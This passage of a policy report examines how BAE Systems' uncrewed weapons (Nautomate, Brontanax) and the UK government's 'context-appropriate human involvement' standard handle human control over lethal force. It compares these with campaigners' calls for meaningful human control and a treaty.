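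If its radio link were jammed, the boat would have to hold its fire or act on earlier permission, as Taranis would if it lost its satellite link. Nautomate has a protocol for lost communications, an emergency stop and limits on where the boat may go. BAE keeps these safety features physically separate from the rest of the system, so that engineers can upgrade the software without recertifying the safety features. This is a good idea, and the same one as Merryweather's governance layer. But the brochure's list of safety features doesn't include a check on firing, and it's unclear whether the emergency stop also stops the gun.

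The brochure also shows why it mattered that a person identified the threat. Nautomate's cameras sort objects into 14 main categories and can tell a sailing boat from a passenger ship or a naval vessel. But smugglers, fishermen and suicide bombers can all use motor boats. They differ in what they are doing and why, which is much harder to tell from a picture.

### Brontanax

BAE unveiled Brontanax, an uncrewed combat aircraft about the size of a Hawk trainer, at the Farnborough air show on 22 July 2026. More than 500 BAE employees had worked on it, according to BAE Systems' *First British Designed Collaborative Combat Aircraft Unveiled*. Jennings (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*, reports that Brontanax is a demonstrator that the Royal Air Force plans to fly in 2027, before fielding an operational aircraft around the end of the decade. Its jobs would include electronic warfare and precision strikes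 alongside crewed aircraft. Dave Holmes, who runs BAE's research arm FalconWorks, said it could perform 70 to 80% of a Typhoon's missions at 20 to 25% of the cost.

BAE has been less specific about who would approve those strikes. The short product description in BAE Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft* calls Brontanax "autonomous" and says it will fly with crewed aircraft, but doesn't mention authorisation. Inside Unmanned Systems' *BAE Bets on Sovereignty, Unveils Brontanax Loyal Wingman to British Military* reports that few firm details of Brontanax's software are public.

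In an earlier project, BAE and QinetiQ agreed in 2023 to explore a family of uncrewed aircraft using BAE's mission management system. ASDNews' *BAE Systems and QinetiQ Collaborate* (2023) describes crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, "all managed by a human decision maker". Brontanax may or may not use the same mission management system. "Managed" is also vague, since a pilot can manage four aircraft by giving each an area to search. BAE's 2016 vision was firmer, because the pilot of the crewed aircraft stayed in charge of the wingman's weapons.

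BAE officials said that Brontanax's weapons bay is compatible with every weapon now in RAF service, according to TWZ's *Brontanax fighter drone is the UK's big leap into collaborative combat aircraft*. Those weapons include Brimstone. If the RAF used Brimstone's area-search mode, the missile would still pick which vehicle to hit after a Typhoon pilot approved Brontanax's attack.

### When approval becomes a formality

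Critics have a more basic complaint about this sort of human control, which applies even when a person approves each target. An operator with 13 seconds per drone can do little except agree with the software, and one who trusts the machine may agree even when there is time to check, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Experts warned the Lords committee that even limited autonomy creates more opportunities for this bias, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*.

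The main evidence comes from air defence, where crews have worked with automatic modes for decades. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), which Drone Wars UK helped to publish, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied these systems and some of their worst accidents. They argue that operators often don't understand how the systems produce their outputs, and lack the time or the wider picture to question them. Burt's *Written Evidence (AIW0008)* records that Drone Wars UK also drew the Lords committee's attention to its work on the limits of human control.

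In one of the accidents, in March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. The soldiers checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received none, and fired in what they took to be self-defence. They were in the loop, but they had about a minute to decide and almost no information beyond the system's output.

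BAE answers worries about autonomy with the bounded authority that Merryweather describes. This deals well with a machine that exceeds its permission, but does much less about a person who gives permission too easily, as the Patriot case shows. The Patriot's computer was applying fixed criteria that British investigators found too broad. A deterministic layer that checked for a hostile classification and a human approval would have found both.

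BAE's two examples differ on this point more than the company's language suggests. In the Nautomate firing, the operator had to work out whether the boat was a threat before the machine did anything with the gun, which is hard to do without looking at the boat. Merryweather's drones present the operator with a target, a route, a weapon and a probability of success, and the operator only has to approve. If the software has been right the last two hundred times, refusing will feel perverse, especially with a brigade waiting to advance.

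The operator may still refuse. A good interface could show the raw images, the other explanations the software considered and any civilians nearby, and a commander could allow enough time to study them. Counting refusals wouldn't show whether these measures worked, because an operator with excellent software may never need to refuse. BAE could learn more by deliberately introducing mistakes, such as having Nautomate mark a fishing boat as a threat without warning the operator, and checking whether the operator approves firing.

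## The UK government's position at the UN and how BAE's compares

### A definition that almost nothing met

British ministers have said for years that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In the 2010s the Ministry of Defence's definitions made this claim easy to make. Its doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing how to achieve its commander's aims. A machine that followed rules written in advance counted only as "automated", even if nobody approved its actions.

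No weapon of the time understood a commander's intent, so the denial was true of everything Britain owned or was likely to buy. The Phalanx ship-defence gun can fire by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense, but the doctrine called it "automated", as Watts points out in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. If Taranis had attacked without human approval, the ministry could have called it automated too, as long as the aircraft was following its programmed rules.

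The distinction was somewhat useful because it separated machines whose behaviour engineers can predict from those whose behaviour they can't, much as BAE's Dave Short later separated airbags from driverless cars. But even a perfectly predictable machine can attack without anyone's approval, and most people who heard the denial would have assumed it was about approval.

The ministry repeated the denial in its 2017 doctrine and promised an "absolute guarantee of human oversight", according to The Verge Today's *UK government killer robots drones weapons*. A year later, a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence urged the government to bring its definition closer to other countries', but the government declined.

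### The 2022 standard

In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry was more candid here than in the old doctrine, because it accepted that Britain might use such weapons.

Ministers still denied having fully autonomous weapons but changed the definition. In a 2024 submission to the UN, quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the government defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability. It said that Britain had none and that no state should develop them. Under this definition, a missile that picks its own target is not fully autonomous as long as the ministry thinks the human involvement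 was appropriate. BAE's denial to PAX in 2019 had the same weakness because it depended on what counted as meaningful control.

The ministry explained the standard most fully in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It says human involvement happens wherever qualified people "exercise judgement to influence, direct or limit" a system's behaviour at any stage of its life, including testing and training before use, setting the system's parameters during use, and investigations afterwards. How much involvement is needed depends on the purpose, the surroundings and the threat. A battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than fighting in a city would.

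It makes sense to count earlier human involvement as well as the last button press, because a hurried operator may have less real control than the engineers who tested the software and the commander who decided where to use it. But almost every weapon has had a designer, a tester and a commander. If their earlier judgements can amount to enough involvement, it is hard to name a weapon that the standard would forbid, and the ministry doesn't name one in its explanation.

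### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The Lords committee on AI in weapon systems heard from BAE director Lord Sedwill in 2023 and published its report that December. It asked the government to adopt working definitions without further delay. Its definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon system was close to the usual one: once activated, the system can use lethal force against targets it has found and chosen without "further intervention by an operator". A "partially" autonomous system would make some of those decisions itself. The committee also wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, especially when selecting and attacking targets, and operators trained well enough to overrule the machine.

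The government agreed that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It accepted the recommendation on training, adding only that an operator needn't know as much about the technology as a software engineer. It refused to adopt any definition.

The main reason it gave was political, that campaigners and some states treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. The Ministry of Defence called this a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine, and feared that adversaries would use a treaty to restrain Britain while ignoring it themselves. It also made the technical objection that the committee's definition covers what a system is capable of doing, so a ban based on it might include a system that its users had prevented from acting autonomously, such as an air-defence battery locked in manual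 mode.

The technical objection is fair against some possible bans, but not against having a definition. A treaty could define autonomous weapons broadly and then restrict how armies use them, as most proposals would for most such weapons. The political objection is stronger, though it amounts to admitting that the government avoided a clear term partly because one would help the other side.

Britain had also endorsed these words at the UN before it objected to them. In March 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States in proposing draft articles that defined autonomous weapon systems almost exactly as the Lords later did, as Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, her submission to the committee. In September 2026 Britain joined the consensus on a similar description in Geneva. It can hardly argue that the words are too vague or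 strange to use, although a government can accept a description for a negotiation without adopting it at home.

### Britain's position on a treaty

Britain has argued in the talks that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that states should work out how to apply it. Its working papers of 2018 and 2020 described human control across a weapon's whole life, the approach that later became policy. The 2023 draft articles included prohibitions, but these were based on existing law.

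Minor gave Britain credit for this work and for endorsing a joint statement at the General Assembly in 2022 that favoured a combination of prohibitions and regulations. But Britain was in a minority in opposing new law, while around 90 states supported negotiating a treaty. She thinks existing law leaves a gap because it doesn't limit the area or duration of a single attack. Commanders used to judge an attack on a particular place at a particular moment, but an autonomous weapon can extend the attack across many square kilometres and several hours, until the commander's legal judgement has little to do with what the weapon finds. The government answers that the duties of distinction and proportionality already forbid an attack that nobody can judge properly. Both could be right, because the law may forbid such attacks in principle but leave a commander unsure whether three hours is too long.

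Britain's votes at the UN don't show whether it supports a binding treaty, because a state can vote for a resolution on autonomous weapons and still oppose such a treaty. In November 2023 Britain was not among the five states that opposed the first General Assembly resolution in committee, or the eight that abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In autumn 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counted 163 states in favour of the latest resolution, but that total does not show how Britain voted.

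A Foreign Office answer from the same autumn gives a better indication of the government's priorities. The Conservative MP Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. Uma Kumaran's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), came on 20 October, less than four weeks before the Review Conference. Kumaran mentioned a separate UN resolution on military AI that Britain had co-sponsored, the international REAIM process on responsible military AI, and work with NATO. The stated aim was to build understanding and find "practical risk-reduction measures". Kumaran did not mention a treaty or the Geneva talks that were about to decide whether to negotiate one. This is consistent with what EU diplomats told Politico, that Britain resisted binding rules in November. It is weaker evidence than a British speech or proposed amendment would be, because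 the question was about military AI in general.

### What ministers said and did in 2026

In late May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, spoke to the Financial Times after a drone industry meeting in Riga. "I always say there must be a human in the loop," he said, but added that Britain needs to be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries wouldn't care about having a human in the loop. The Financial Times also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

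Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described this as considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, but the 2022 policy asks only for appropriate human involvement, which need not mean approving each target. Carns insisted that the remarks were consistent with the policy and pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so would put pressure on the law of responsibility and civilian protection.

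Making human *involvement* optional would be a bigger change, because the government would have to abandon the 2022 standard and its statement to the UN. A commander who sends a missile into a valley is still involved, even if the missile chooses which tank to hit. Carns didn't propose making involvement optional. The remarks are better evidence that the existing standard already allows a person to be out of the loop than that ministers had decided to change it.

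Meanwhile, in its *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), published on 20 February, the Ministry of Defence asked companies and others which rules slowed them down. The review mainly covers safety and operating rules, from development and testing to deployment, and leaves out procurement. Its questions are about cost, delay and barriers to trials, not who approves an attack. On 8 July Luke Pollard, minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament the aim was to "ease the burden on industry and drive innovation", according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*.

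The review could still affect human control indirectly. The ministry invited evidence about any other policy that adds time or cost, and a company could argue that requiring human approval does both. Faster testing would also bring more autonomous systems into service under a standard that remains vague. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August, Britain also gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training military AI. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use such systems.

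On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. This is poor evidence of a change in weapons policy, although "always" would literally include weapons. Burnham was warning about AI that improves itself without human direction, and the international compact he proposed covers human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but not weapons.

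### Twelve questions for the government

In 2019 Article 36 drew up twelve questions about weapons that use sensors to determine where and when to apply force. The questions are a practical way to find out what "context-appropriate" means, and Minor put them to the government again through the Lords committee.

Five ask whether particular weapons or uses would be acceptable:

- a weapon that identifies people as targets from biometric data;
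- one that picks out groups by perceived race, gender or age;
- one whose description of a target can change after activation without a person checking it;
- one whose users know what it is meant to attack, but not which physical features it actually recognises;
- one whose users don't know what else it might mistake for a target.

The other seven are about whether certain rules are reasonable. Some of these rules would require users to limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, to make their legal judgement close enough to the attack for it still to apply, and to avoid places where military objects are mixed with civilian ones that the weapon would also attack. The remaining two concern users' responsibility for checking the risk to civilians and their understanding of the weapon's effects.

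In its 2024 explanation, the government touches on several of these subjects without answering the questions. It promises that commanders will understand a system's capabilities and limitations, and mentions setting parameters, but doesn't commit Britain to a limit on area or time. Its failure to answer the question about physical features can be defended, because modern image recognition often works in ways that even its designers can't fully describe, and a flat prohibition might rule out software that performs very well in tests. The same defence doesn't work for weapons that select people by race. It is hard to imagine when this would be appropriate, so the government could answer that question without losing any flexibility it should want.

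The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots says the 2022 standard "could mean almost anything". Drone Wars UK, a member of the campaign, calls it "vague to the point of meaninglessness" in *Killing By Code*. The government replies that the details must vary but that the requirement of lawful and ethical effect is "immutable". That requirement is a real constraint, but it comes from the law and the ministry's ethical principles, so it would apply without the standard. The campaigners are right that the standard adds little that an outsider could check.

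These criticisms are of the government rather than BAE, and the campaigners' case is mainly against states. Minor's submission names no arms company, and the treaty it calls for would bind states, which would then regulate their own manufacturers. Most criticism of BAE has come from other groups in the campaign's network. PAX ranked it as a medium concern, and Drone Wars UK worried about Taranis. Stop Killer Robots itself welcomed Roger Carr's remarks in 2016.

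### One weapon under three standards

Suppose an army gives an armed drone 30 minutes to search a valley five kilometres across for one model of mobile missile launcher. If the drone recognises one, it attacks without further human approval.

| | BAE Systems | British government | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | "human in the loop" for key decisions (2018, 2020); "the right decisions in human hands" (2026) | "context-appropriate human involvement" | "meaningful human control" |
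| **Limits on area and time** | Area limits are among the checks in its 2026 model | Depend on the context | Required |
| **New treaty** | No stated position found | Has considered existing law sufficient | In favour |
| **The 30-minute search** | Forbidden if a person must approve each target; otherwise possible | Allowed in a suitable setting | Possible, if users understand the weapon and the valley |

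The government would probably allow the search if the valley were a battlefield with few civilians. It would want more human involvement in a city, though its standard doesn't specify how much more.

The campaign group Article 36 might allow it too, because the drone looks for vehicles rather than people and its users have fixed the area and the time. They would also need to cap the number of strikes and know what else the drone might mistake for a launcher, such as a crane lorry. A thirty-minute search may still be too long. At 40 kilometres an hour, a lorry that was 20 kilometres away when the commander approved the search could reach the valley by the time it ended. This might not matter on an empty road, but on a busy one the commander would be approving an attack without knowing who would be there.

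BAE's answer depends on which of its statements one uses. If "human in the loop" has its usual meaning, the 2018 statement forbids the search, because nobody approves the attack on the particular launcher. On this reading BAE is stricter than the government and, in this case, than Article 36. But BAE never defined the "key decisions" that need a person, so it could say sending the drone was the key decision. Its 2026 model of delegated authority could also permit the search if the commander had authorised it in advance.

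BAE follows the government most clearly in its 2019 reply to PAX, where it supported "our customers' view" on human input. If the customer accepts a 30-minute search, that reply gives BAE no reason to refuse to build the drone. In its public statements, BAE also doesn't set a maximum search time, answer Article 36's questions about targeting people, or take a side on a treaty, all of which the government and campaigners argue about.

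### Does either influence the other?

BAE's wording has also become more flexible since the government adopted its context-dependent standard in 2022. The company wrote of a "human in the loop" in 2018 and 2020, but in 2026 its technology director described delegated authority without using that phrase. BAE may have followed the government, its biggest British customer, or the war in Ukraine and better software could have pushed both in the same direction. A few statements by different people are also weak evidence of a trend.

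The evidence that government policy shapes what BAE builds is stronger than the evidence that BAE shapes policy, because it comes from statements by people at BAE. Carr described the company's role as building to governments' specifications, and the Taranis programme manager allowed that the rules of engagement might change. The evidence that BAE influences policy mostly shows that it has access to government. BAE submitted evidence to the Lords, and a former national security adviser has sat on its board. Showing influence would require something like a BAE submission asking for a particular change that the ministry then made.

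Campaigners have also had access to the ministry. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director and then the coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, sat on its AI ethics panel in 2023. The government now says it maintains "meaningful human control", the phrase Article 36 brought into the debate ten years earlier, but "through context-appropriate human involvement". The campaigners have probably influenced the government's vocabulary more visibly than BAE has, but they have not won the limits or the treaty they wanted the phrase to support.
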